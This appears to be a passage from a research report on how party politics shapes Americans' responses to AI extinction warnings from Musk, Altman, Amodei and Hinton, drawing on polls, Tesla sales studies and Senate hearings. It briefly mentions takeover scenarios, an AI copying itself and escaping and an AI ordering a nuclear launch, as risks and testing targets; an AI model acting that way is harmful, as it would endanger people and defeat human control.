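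The two firms also reached different people. Co/efficient contacted registered voters by text message and landline, and 60% of its respondents rarely or never used AI tools. Verasight used a panel to survey adults, whether or not they were registered to vote. The release gives net scores but not the favorable and unfavorable shares, so it is hard to know how co/efficient counted people who had never heard of Amodei. Amodei's rating was better than Altman's in both polls.

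The young adults reversed that order, probably because of how the question was asked. For Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, 35% said they trusted him and 65% said they did not. Those shares add up to 100%, so the survey apparently didn't offer "I don't know who that is" as an answer. Someone who has never heard of Amodei can hardly say that they trust him to act responsibly. The 76% who said they did not trust him probably include many such people, so the result doesn't show that young Americans see him as less honest than Musk, whom about 70% did not trust.

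Partisan responses to a warning depend partly on whether people distrust the person giving it or haven't heard of him. People who distrust Altman may discount what he says about extinction, and if they are mostly in one party, naming him will affect that party's response more than the other's. People who haven't heard of him won't react to his name, though they might react to a description such as "the head of OpenAI."

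Pollsters can also ask about the speakers as a group. On November 13, 2026, a YouGov daily question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), was about "the leaders of major AI companies." A Democrat thinking of Musk and a Republican thinking of Altman could give the same answer while disagreeing about both men.

### The parties and the companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies by reputation, compares Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI and Anthropic as companies. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's party gap in 2026 was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall that year, and OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic has no earlier score because Harris first included it in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

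To produce the scores, the Harris Poll (2026) first asked 6,226 people which companies stood out as having the best or worst reputations, and used the answers to choose the 100 most visible. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, another 18,523 people each rated two companies they said they knew on six aspects of reputation. About 325 people rated each company.

That is a small number to divide by party. If a third of OpenAI's raters were Republicans and a third were Democrats, there were about 108 of each. Harris doesn't say how widely individual scores vary, but if their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 20 points, the standard error of the party gap is:

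20 × √(1/108 + 1/108) ≈ 2.7 points

The margin of error is about twice that, or 5 points. A 12-point gap is well outside what chance would produce. A 1-point gap could easily be a gap of 5 in either direction. The growth from 1 to 12 points compares two surveys, so its margin is larger, about 7.5 points, but the 11-point increase still exceeds it.

Harris attributes the change to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated wealth, and to the Trump administration's support for AI. It also found that Democrats were significantly less likely than Republicans to trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. The gap between the parties also widened for Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and Musk's X. Because the change affected so many companies at once, it probably has little to do with Altman personally, and his gift to Trump's inaugural fund can't explain the wider gap for TikTok.

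The gap still matters for Altman's warnings. His partisan messenger effect was expected to be near zero in earlier sections because either party could claim him. If Republicans now think better of his company, his name might help a warning more among them than among Democrats. But in the chatbot experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Perhaps Republicans admire OpenAI as a successful American business but suspect that ChatGPT leans left. If so, the effect of Altman's name might depend on whether he is introduced as a businessman or as the maker of ChatGPT.

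Altman's warnings could also have less effect on the party that rates him higher. A Republican who trusts OpenAI to build AI responsibly has a reason to worry less when Altman mentions extinction, because he seems able to handle the danger. A Democrat who thinks the company is reckless could take the same warning as an admission that its work is dangerous.

Anthropic's small partisan gap is more surprising because the company fought publicly with the Trump administration. It refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War blacklisted it. The dispute could easily have turned Republicans against Anthropic and made Amodei an out-party speaker. Slingshot found that people in both parties praised the refusal, but its question included a short account of the dispute that presented Anthropic's side favorably.

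Harris finished interviewing on March 3, which may also have been too early to capture the full reaction. Only people who said they knew Anthropic could rate it, and in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of adults had heard of its model Claude, against 90% for ChatGPT. People who know Claude may be better informed or more interested in technology than those who don't, so the 1-point gap may not apply to the rest of the public, who might divide by party once they learn about the dispute, or might not care.

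### Hinton and trust in scientists

There is no poll on Hinton, so the nearest substitute is a poll on scientists. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults on October 7–16, 2025. They report that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but their summary gives no figures. In most national polls since the pandemic, Democrats have trusted scientists more than Republicans have. In the 2025 survey, nearly equal shares of Democrats (85%) and Republicans (84%) saw at least some risk to society from AI.

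If people see Hinton as a typical scientist, his name should help a warning more among Democrats than among Republicans, giving him a negative partisan messenger effect. This should hold even among people who know nothing about his remarks on Trump, whereas the mechanism in earlier sections made his effect negative only among people who knew his politics.

Trust in scientists is a weak substitute for trust in Hinton. When people say whether they trust scientists, they may be thinking of vaccines or the climate, which the parties have fought over for years. Walter and colleagues found that ideology is a poorer guide to opinions of AI scientists. Hinton also spent years at Google, so some people may associate him with the technology companies, while others may give him extra credit for leaving. He is also criticizing his own field, which few of the scientists people have in mind are doing.

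Trusting science also doesn't seem to make people more afraid of AI. Eom and colleagues sorted respondents by the "cultural authority of science," which combines trust in science, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as very or extremely risky for society | 53% | 44% | 48% |
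| Support research that involves AI | 50% | 59% | 75% |

People who respect science most were no more worried than people who respect it least, and were far more enthusiastic about AI research. So the people most inclined to believe Hinton because he is a scientist are also the most inclined to support the research he fears. His warning might surprise them and so carry more weight, by Calvert's reasoning about unexpected advice. Or they might trust their good opinion of science as a whole over one scientist's view.

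People seem to prefer that scientists, rather than executives, make decisions about AI. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, adults most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to decide how the most powerful AI develops. The companies building it came fourth. This is encouraging for Hinton, but an organization is easier to trust than an individual who has voiced opinions about the midterms.

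### How fame limits the effect of a name

In April 2025, 54% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they didn't know enough about the people and organizations leading AI development to say whether those leaders represented their interests. Another 37% said they did not, and 5% said they did. In a Caltech survey, at least 92% of registered voters had heard of each of five large technology companies, including Google and Amazon, but fewer had heard of the newer AI companies. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of a company the survey had invented, so few respondents were pretending to recognize names.

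A speaker's name can't affect people who attach no meaning to it. Suppose it has a partisan messenger effect of 10 points among people with a favorable or unfavorable view of him and none among everyone else. The effect in the whole sample is then 10 points multiplied by the share with a view. The table takes those shares from Verasight's April figures and applies the earlier sample-size formula, with four groups and 80% power.

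| Speaker | Share with a favorable or unfavorable view | Effect in the whole sample | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 81% | 8.1 points | 4,800 |
| Altman | 46% | 4.6 points | 14,800 |
| Amodei | 25% | 2.5 points | 50,200 |

If people with an opinion of Musk and people with an opinion of Amodei reacted equally strongly, the reaction would be fairly easy to detect for Musk and very hard to detect for Amodei. The difference is probably larger in practice, because YouGov's figures show that Republicans and Democrats hold nearly opposite views of Musk, while nothing suggests a division that deep over the other two.

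Describing the speakers to participants would change this. If an experiment introduced Amodei as "the head of an AI company that fought the Trump administration," everyone would have a cue, and his effect could become large. But the experiment would then measure reactions to that description, and most voters who see his name in the news don't already have that reaction. He may not stay obscure, though, and if he becomes as well known as Musk, the parties could come to disagree about him.

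### Why a rating is not a persuasive effect

A large party gap in ratings is weak evidence of how large the messenger effect will be. The bias notices in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made ChatGPT less persuasive but did not eliminate its influence, and Democrats' very low opinion of Musk may weaken his warnings in the same way. By Calvert's argument, a low rating can even strengthen a warning if listeners think the speaker loses money by giving it.

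Ratings would be more useful if researchers collected them from the same people who later read a warning. They could ask about Musk, Altman and Hinton at least a week before the experiment, among questions about other well-known people, and then check whether those who rated a speaker lowest reacted least to his warning. Asking on the same day would be a mistake, because someone who has just called Musk corrupt is already thinking about his character when the warning appears.

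## Elon Musk before and after he joined Republican politics

Opinion of Musk was much less partisan in 2021 than in 2025. According to NBC polls cited in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), 21% of Democrats viewed him positively and 28% negatively in August 2021, while 30% of Republicans viewed him positively and 17% negatively. By March 2025, 92% of Democrats viewed him negatively and 75% of Republicans viewed him positively. The gap between the parties in net favorability grew from 20 points to 152.

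Musk warned about AI before, during and after his move into Republican politics, so the move can serve as a natural experiment. But several other things changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his politics.

### The two records

| Date | Warnings about AI | Politics and business |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Compares AI to "summoning the demon" | Supports mostly Democrats |
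| Mid-2017 | Tells US governors that AI threatens civilization and needs regulation | Quits Trump's advisory councils over climate policy |
| March 2018 | Calls AI far more dangerous than nuclear warheads | |
| October 2022 | | Completes his purchase of Twitter |
| March 2023 | Signs the letter asking for a six-month pause | |
| July 2023 | | Launches xAI |
| July 2024 | | Endorses Trump |
| August 2024 | Supports SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety | |
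| Early 2025 | Puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 20% | Leads the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cuts federal spending |
| June 2025 | | Quarrels with Trump over a tax and spending bill |
| July 2026 | Repeats the estimate but says AI can't be stopped | Starts his heaviest spending on the midterms |
| September 2026 | Proposes that AI companies test each other's models | Appears with Trump after a White House meeting on AI |
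| November 2026 | | Says he is "not MAGA" |
| December 2026 | Names AI as one of three things that could end humanity | |

Musk's estimate of the danger from AI has hardly changed. In March 2024, four months before he endorsed Trump, he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the risk was 10% to 20%. He gave the same range a year later, while he was leading DOGE, and again in an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*.

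In the spring of 2026, Slingshot Strategies read Americans two of Musk's old warnings about AI, one from the 2017 speech and one from his 2018 comparison of AI with warheads. Musk was not an ally of Trump when he made them. No pollster read the same sentences to Republicans and Democrats in 2018, so there are no earlier responses to compare with those from 2026.

Musk's advice changed. In 2017 he wanted governors to regulate AI before it did harm, and in 2023 he wanted companies to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. By July 2026 he saw no way to stop "this incredible momentum of AI and robots". He expected humans to lose control of the world within 10 years, but thought "incredible abundance for all" was the more likely outcome.

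He sounded more worried that September, when he agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported his remarks at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. When an interviewer asked whether everyone would be dead in 10 years, Musk joked that everyone would die one day anyway. He then said the risk would grow unless companies did more about safety, and gave the example of an AI taking over military systems and ordering a nuclear launch. He wanted the leading companies to test each other's models before release, and thought China might agree to join. In December he listed AI alongside natural disasters and world war, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026).

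In 2017 Musk demanded AI regulation, but in July 2026 he said regulation could not stop AI. If Republicans became more receptive to him in between, the reason could be his politics or the change in his message, which had become easier for them to accept.

His politics also changed gradually. He bought Twitter almost two years before he endorsed Trump, and reinstated Trump's account within weeks of the purchase. Six weeks after the endorsement, he supported SB 1047, a Democratic state senator's bill. In 2024 he told a rally that he was "dark MAGA" and gave at least $288 million to help Trump and other Republicans. By mid-October 2026 he had given another $474 million, according to Világgazdaság's *Elon Musk ezzel végleg szakít Trumppal?* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a *New York Times* tally. About $212 million of this went toward the Texas Senate race, which the Republican lost.

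Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025 interrupted their alliance but did not end it. That month, Musk gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. A photograph in Neal (2026), *Musk's Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed*, shows Trump presenting him with the National Medal of Science on October 8, 2026.

Musk, a Republican donor, distanced himself from Trump's movement again after the 2026 midterms. On November 18, while traveling with Trump in China, he said he saw "positives and negatives in both parties" and would have spent less if he could do it over, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk says he's "not MAGA"* (2026). Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was unmoved and replied, "You are still getting a subpoena."

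### Tesla's lost customers

No one has measured how this record changed responses to Musk's AI warnings, but researchers have measured its effect on Tesla sales. Gillingham and colleagues at Yale obtained monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in US counties from March 2020 to April 2025. They measured each county's politics by averaging the Democratic share of its vote in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They compared how Tesla sales changed in more and less Democratic counties after October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

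Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Anything that affects every county equally, such as a shortage of parts, drops out of the comparison. The design normally requires that the counties followed parallel trends beforehand, but Tesla was already gaining ground faster in Democratic counties.

Gillingham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. One was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. Imagine one county where everyone votes Democratic and another where everyone votes Republican. Before October 2022, the Democratic county's lead in Tesla sales grew by 0.147 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards, it shrank by 0.048 a month. By April 2025, 30 months later, the lead was smaller than the old trend predicted by:

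(0.147 + 0.048) × 30 ≈ 5.9 Teslas per 10,000 vehicles, in that month alone

A straight-line trend is a strong assumption over 30 months, since Democratic counties could have run out of early enthusiasts. The researchers' other method compares Tesla sales with sales of rival electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties. Those rival sales would also have slowed if enthusiasm had run out. This comparison counts each customer who switches from Tesla to a rival twice, as a lost Tesla sale and a gained rival sale, so the researchers halved the result.

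The straight-line method gives 1.02 million lost Tesla sales by April 2025, and the comparison with rivals gives 1.26 million. Those losses equal 67% to 83% of Tesla's actual sales, so Musk's politics reduced its sales by about 40% to 45%. The effect grew over time, and in the first quarter of 2025, while Musk was leading DOGE, Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without his politics.

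These working-paper estimates have not been peer reviewed. They may be too high because both methods compare changes in the number of cars sold rather than percentage changes, and Tesla sold far more cars in Democratic counties to begin with. Suppose it sold 20 per 10,000 vehicles in a Democratic county and 5 in a Republican one, then lost a fifth of its sales everywhere because rivals had brought out better cars. The Democratic county would lose 4 sales and the Republican county 1, and the methods would wrongly attribute the difference of 3 to Musk.

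The raw sales figures suggest that better rivals do not fully explain Tesla's weaker sales. If rivals had hurt Tesla equally everywhere, sales should have flattened in Republican counties too. Instead, sales there kept rising slowly, while sales in the most Democratic fifth of counties leveled off and then fell. The timing also fits Musk's behavior, because the decline steepened in late 2024, when he was campaigning for Trump.

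Democrats' opinion of Musk began to decline soon after he bought Twitter, well before he endorsed anyone for president in 2024. The decline seems to have started around the time he signed the pause letter in March 2023, so a comparison that treats 2023 as "before" would miss part of the change.

### Who stopped buying

County data cannot show which individuals stopped buying Teslas. The researchers could estimate only the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' responses to Musk, so they had to assume a value for one party's response. They assumed Republicans did not respond, partly because surveys had found little sign that Musk was winning them over.

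They checked this assumption against a YouGov poll from March 2025, which asked people whether Musk himself affected their interest in owning a Tesla.

| 2024 vote | Musk is a reason to own or consider a Tesla | Musk is a reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2% | 71% |
| Republican | 3% | 7% |

Slightly more Republican voters said that Musk put them off buying a Tesla than said he attracted them to one. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with these figures and the calculation that uses them. The researchers found that allowing for a small Republican response would change their estimate of lost sales by 8% at most. The 71% is probably inflated by people who would never have bought a Tesla but gave Musk as the reason.

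The 2024 and 2025 surveys in *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles* (Flores, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) come closer to an experiment on the messenger. The researchers ran five surveys between August 2023 and March 2025. In the last four, with 500 to 700 people each, they randomly asked some people how likely they were to buy "an electric vehicle" and others how likely they were to buy "a Tesla". The question was otherwise the same, so the comparison is similar to giving people the same warning with or without a name attached.

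*Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025) reports that liberals wanted an electric vehicle but not a Tesla, and that their reluctance to buy a Tesla grew as Musk moved right. Conservatives were unlikely to buy any electric vehicle, and calling it a Tesla made no significant difference to them. By the end of the study, liberals were about as unwilling to buy a Tesla as conservatives were. From May 2024 the researchers also asked people to rate Musk's warmth and competence, and willingness to buy a Tesla fell most among liberals who rated him lowest.

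Liberals account for almost all of this partisan gap. In the terms used for AI warnings, Musk's partisan messenger effect would be positive because his name put liberals off, even though it won over no conservatives. "Tesla" isn't a pure measure of reactions to Musk, since the word also brings to mind a price and a style of car, but those associations hardly explain why the gap among liberals widened as his politics became better known.

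The researchers had expected more interest from conservatives. Amanda Carrico, one of the team, said in CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) that they thought a conservative champion might make electric vehicles less divisive. But liberals' interest in electric vehicles of any brand also fell slightly.

That last result looks inconsistent with the sales data, which show rivals gaining almost every customer Tesla lost. This may be because the sales researchers counted ordinary hybrids as rivals. When they looked only at California and excluded ordinary hybrids, they found no sign that other makers of electric cars and plug-in hybrids had gained Tesla's lost customers. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the top of its margin of error, those makers gained only about a quarter of the lost sales. Some Californians who rejected Tesla seem to have given up on fully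 electric cars too.

Some people who reject Musk's AI warnings may take the danger just as seriously when Hinton describes it, as a driver might buy an electric car from another company. Others may come to see worry about extinction as one of Musk's causes and lose interest in it whoever is speaking. Campaigners would lose a speaker in the first case and part of their audience in the second.

### Twitter's users after the takeover

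*Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) studied opinions rather than car purchases, using a Pew Research Center panel that surveys the same Americans repeatedly. It compared people who used Twitter daily in May 2021 with people who used it less or not at all, before and after Musk bought it. Grouping people by their 2021 habits was important because many liberals later left Twitter and many conservatives joined.

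The researchers combined 8,362 people's answers to 145 questions on subjects such as race, taxes and foreign policy. After Musk took over Twitter, people who had used it daily before the takeover moved to the right by about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations relative to everyone else. The smallest estimate equals about a third of the gap between men and women, or 15% of the gap between Black and white respondents. A separate national panel showed a similar or larger shift.

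Several checks suggest that Twitter caused the rightward shift among its daily users. They were not drifting right before the takeover. People who used other social networks but not Twitter daily shifted little. The shift appeared only among those who stayed on the platform, though the people who left may have differed in other ways.

The rightward shift in opinions on issues was largest among moderate conservatives and people who paid little attention to politics, and absent among strong Democrats and the most liberal users. This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts for a message prominent enough to reach inattentive people. The overall effect on support for the Republican Party was close to zero because Republicans became more favorable to the party while strong Democrats became less favorable.

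Musk changed what people saw, but he may not have persuaded them himself. After his takeover, the platform showed users more posts from Musk, from conservative accounts and from accounts they did not follow. The study can't separate his influence from that of the thousands of other people whose posts users saw. By contrast, an AI warning from Musk reaches most Americans through a headline or a clip and doesn't change what else they read that day.

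Users moved right on race, economic fairness and the war in Ukraine, where Musk agreed with much of the right, but not on climate, immigration or abortion, where his views were less conservative than his party's. Extinction from AI belongs with the second group, since Musk has spent years calling for guardrails and Trump has been dismissive of them. If the same pattern holds for AI, owning the platform probably did little to spread Musk's view of it among Republicans.

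None of the 145 questions was about AI. The closest was whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does. Serlin and Yorgason calculated how closely answers to each question followed the main left-right divide, and this one scored 0.010, compared with 0.070 for a question about the Black Lives Matter movement. Opinions on regulating technology companies barely followed party lines in those years, so Musk's change of side could not build on an established partisan divide over technology.

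### From cars to warnings

The Tesla results probably overstate how much Democrats discount Musk's AI warnings. Buying a Tesla means paying Musk's company a lot of money. The car is also visible to the neighbors, which is why some owners put stickers on theirs saying that they bought them before they knew "Elon was crazy". A Democrat who would never drive a Tesla can still believe Musk's warnings about AI, because that belief can remain private and doesn't involve paying him.

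DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment points the same way. Even the stronger notice about bias reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by only 28%, while Musk's politics seem to have reduced Tesla's sales by at least 40% across buyers of all parties. The loss among Democrats alone must have been larger. The two figures measure different things, and Democrats dislike Musk more than ChatGPT, but dislike seems to reduce persuasion less than it reduces sales.

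The Tesla evidence could understate Musk's influence on Republicans' views of AI. Conservatives had reasons to avoid electric cars that had nothing to do with him, including the price and the association with environmentalism. Those reasons do not apply to agreeing with him about AI, and in January 2026 Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to expect AI to harm society. Republicans might therefore have accepted his warnings even though they did not buy his cars. The Tesla evidence gives roughly an upper limit for Democrats' rejection of Musk on AI and a lower limit for Republicans' attraction to him.

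It is also easier to respond to Musk's politics when buying a car than when hearing one of his AI warnings. Someone shopping for a car has to choose a brand and can easily switch to another, but hardly anyone has to decide what they think of an AI warning. Most people who dislike Musk may ignore the warning, then answer a pollster's question about AI without thinking of him.

### A warning from the owner of an AI company

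Musk's business interests changed during the same period as his politics. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 to develop AI responsibly, and left its board in 2018. He registered xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared, and announced the company that July. Skeptics could argue that by signing the letter he was asking his competitors to wait while he caught up.

Musk announced xAI a year before he endorsed Trump, so the effect of his stake in AI is hard to separate from the effect of his politics. A Democrat who trusted his warnings in 2018 and distrusts them now could be reacting to either. Comparing the change among Democrats with the change among Republicans helps, but only if both parties care equally about his stake in AI.

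The table shows why, with invented figures for Musk's messenger effect on support for slowing AI.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger effect in 2018 | +1 | +2 |
| Messenger effect in 2026 | 0 | −9 |
| Change | −1 | −11 |

Musk's partisan messenger effect rose by 10 points, from −1 to +9, after he joined Republican politics. If owning xAI lowered his effect by 4 points in each party, his politics must have added 3 points among Republicans and subtracted 7 among Democrats. His politics still account for the full 10-point rise, because the xAI effect is the same in both parties and cancels out.

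But the Harris Poll found that Democrats trust technology companies less than Republicans do. Suppose Musk loses 6 points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans because he owns xAI. His politics would then have subtracted only 5 points among Democrats and added 2 among Republicans, which accounts for 7 of the 10 points. A researcher who attributed all 10 to his support for Trump would overstate its effect by nearly half.

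Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025 could have shown whether party loyalty or his business interests better explained how partisans responded to his AI warnings. The dispute lasted a few months, during which he still owned xAI and had not changed his estimate of the risk. If Republicans had followed him out of party loyalty, they should have taken his warnings less seriously that summer, and Democrats might have taken them slightly more seriously. If people discounted his warnings mainly because of his business interests, neither party should have changed much. No one seems to have surveyed partisans about this at the time, and it is too late to do so now.

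### Whether Republicans took up the warning

There appears to be no before-and-after measure of how Republicans responded to Musk's AI warnings as he became their ally. The available evidence suggests that he did not persuade many of them to share his concerns.

Electric vehicles are the closest precedent. Musk was already their best-known champion when he joined the right, and conservatives accepted him without embracing electric vehicles. AI risk may be easier for them to adopt because it is less strongly associated with the left. But a script that relied partly on Musk's warnings did not persuade the conservatives in Engagious' first focus groups, in July 2026, even though he had been helping Republicans for two years.

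Musk has also given Republicans little reason to connect his politics with AI. He said he spent money on the midterms to keep Democrats from controlling the White House and both houses of Congress in 2029. He told the same interviewer that he also opposed a Republican supermajority, according to Commander (2026), in *Elon Musk Says "I'm not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*. Republicans could tell from his donations which candidates he wanted to win, but not that extinction from AI was a reason to vote for them. On September 29, he appeared at the White House alongside Trump, whose message about AI was far more reassuring than his own.

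MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) includes a photograph of the two men there with Mike Johnson, who had warned against emergency regulation. It also reports that Musk has spent more than $276 million since July, so he was closest to the party just as its leaders were playing down the danger.

Researchers could still make part of the missing comparison. Pew has asked its panel since 2021 whether AI makes people more concerned than excited, so Serlin and Yorgason's method would work for that question too. If Musk's platform, Twitter, had spread his worries about AI, earlier daily users who stayed on it should have become more concerned than similar people who were not on it. This would measure the platform's effect on general concern about AI, but not how people respond to an extinction warning with Musk's name on it.

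Any such study is difficult because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about a month after Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. Heavy users of social media probably heard more about ChatGPT, and sooner, than other people. The Tesla study could use rival cars to account for changes in the market, but there is no equivalent for AI, because news about it reached everyone who might have heard Musk's warnings.

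Researchers may have a better opportunity in 2027 to measure how Musk's politics affect responses to his warnings. Democrats will control Congress and have promised to investigate the Trump administration, with Musk as a likely target. Musk is also telling interviewers that he is not MAGA, which McGreevy (2026), in *Elon Musk says he is 'not MAGA,' in departure from past comments*, described to Fox Business readers as an apparent break with Trump's movement. Republicans could lose faith in him, or rally to him if Democrats pursue him. Carrico doubts that liberals would return to him quickly, since she thinks political associations are "very sticky". Researchers who test a warning with and without Musk's name before the hearings begin would have the baseline that nobody collected in 2022.

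## How Congress received Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton

Members of Congress have been responding to Altman and Hinton since the spring of 2023. News broke on May 1 that Hinton had left Google, and Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16. Senators have bills to promote and can skip events whose hosts they dislike, so their behavior is a poor guide to how voters respond. It does show how well-informed partisans treat a warning.

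### Altman asks for a license

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the May 2023 hearing, and Josh Hawley was the subcommittee's senior Republican. Altman told them that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain capability level and could revoke those licenses. It would also set safety standards, such as testing whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check that companies met them. Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to administer such rules himself, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

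The senators' responses did not split along party lines. Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, could not remember a large company pleading with the Senate to regulate it. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, wanted an agency that could move faster than Congress. Blumenthal warned that companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked enough money and expertise. Hawley thought industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and asked why Congress shouldn't let people sue AI companies instead.

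That September, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body, along with a right to sue. Altman's main request had become part of a bipartisan plan within four months, though he was not solely responsible. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes OpenAI, testified beside him and also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, argued against one.

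Altman's friendly reception at the hearing is also weak evidence of whether senators believed that AI could kill everyone. Blumenthal read out a line that Altman had written in 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said that his worst fear was the industry causing "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named it. Much of the rest of the hearing concerned elections, copyright and privacy.

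In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults that ended the day before the hearing, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity, as did 70% of Trump's voters and 60% of Biden's. Republicans were already at least as worried as Democrats before Altman spoke. Repeating the question a week later could have shown whether either party's views had changed, although few voters watch subcommittee hearings and the Center for AI Safety's statement came out two weeks after the hearing.

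Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who then led the Senate, moved much of the discussion that autumn into nine private "AI Insight Forums". Altman and Musk both attended the first. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked Schumer to open the meetings, complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how Republicans and Democrats questioned the two men.

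### What he asked for two years later

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, when Republicans controlled it, for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz chaired the committee, and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave also appeared. When Cruz asked about making companies get government approval before they release powerful AI, Altman said that would be "disastrous". He wanted more electricity and data centers, and one light set of federal rules instead of 50 sets of state rules.

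Requiring a license for a few very capable systems is different from requiring approval for every release, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other. But they nearly do, and senators could reasonably ask what had changed. By then OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Musk supported.

Altman may have changed his position because he came to think that regulation would do more harm than he had expected, or that competition with China had become more urgent. He may have wanted rules only while they seemed likely to hold back smaller rivals. Or he may have been telling each chairman what he wanted to hear, since Blumenthal wanted safeguards and Cruz wanted fewer rules. Whichever explanation is right, senators from either party have a reason to discount Altman's requests that is unrelated to how he votes.

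The reversal also makes the two hearings weaker evidence about the role of party. A Democratic chairman and then a Republican one received Altman warmly, but he brought a different message each time. He may have been popular with both parties because he suited his message to each audience, without persuading either.

### The argument over motives

In September 2026 Altman called for caution again, endorsing Amodei's proposal within hours of its publication, The Straits Times reported. He was now disagreeing with a Republican president and most Republican leaders, so the theory that he tells people in power what they want to hear explains this warning poorly.

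By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, Altman would deserve some credit for that, but several Republicans gave him and the other executives none. Cruz told Raw Story, a left-leaning site, that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning they wanted rules to protect them from competition. Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had often asked him to regulate them when he was governor because they did not want competitors. He added that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

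Others shared the Republicans' suspicion. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* quotes Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future as saying that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires". Melat Kiros, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Colorado, said that Congress could not expect "the very people who got us into this mess" to regulate themselves.

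| Critic | Suspected motive | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Locking in market dominance | Be wary of rules the companies ask for |
| Ted Budd, Republican senator | Selling security products later | Don't slow down, but put engineers to work on safety |
| Evan Greer, digital rights campaigner | Writing the rules themselves | Heed the warnings, but take advice from independent experts |
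| Melat Kiros, Democratic candidate | Avoiding outside regulation | Regulate AI and keep companies out of the process |

The critics all have a low opinion of the people giving the warnings but disagree about policy. Greer and Kiros judge the warning separately from the people giving it, and conclude that the danger is a reason to regulate the companies more strictly. Cruz treats the request for regulation as part of the scheme. Distrust therefore seems to lose Altman some support on both sides, but each side's existing view of regulation determines how it acts on that distrust.

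Trump and Cruz both distrust the warnings, but for conflicting reasons. Cruz thinks the rules would enrich the companies, while Trump thinks they might ruin them. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about that risk, the executives are warning against their own interest, which is a reason to believe them more than usual. Trump instead concluded that the claim that AI would destroy the world was a "hoax".

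Cruz's record is more mixed than his remark to Raw Story suggests. Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*, a Romanian report that cites the *Guardian*, says he called the risk from AI "catastrophic" and recalled his alarm at Musk's estimate of it. Musk also runs an AI company, so Cruz seems to have taken one AI executive's warning seriously and seen a scheme in similar warnings from others. The difference could reflect a partisan messenger effect. It could also reflect an objection to regulation, which the other executives requested, while Musk gave Cruz only an estimate of the risk.

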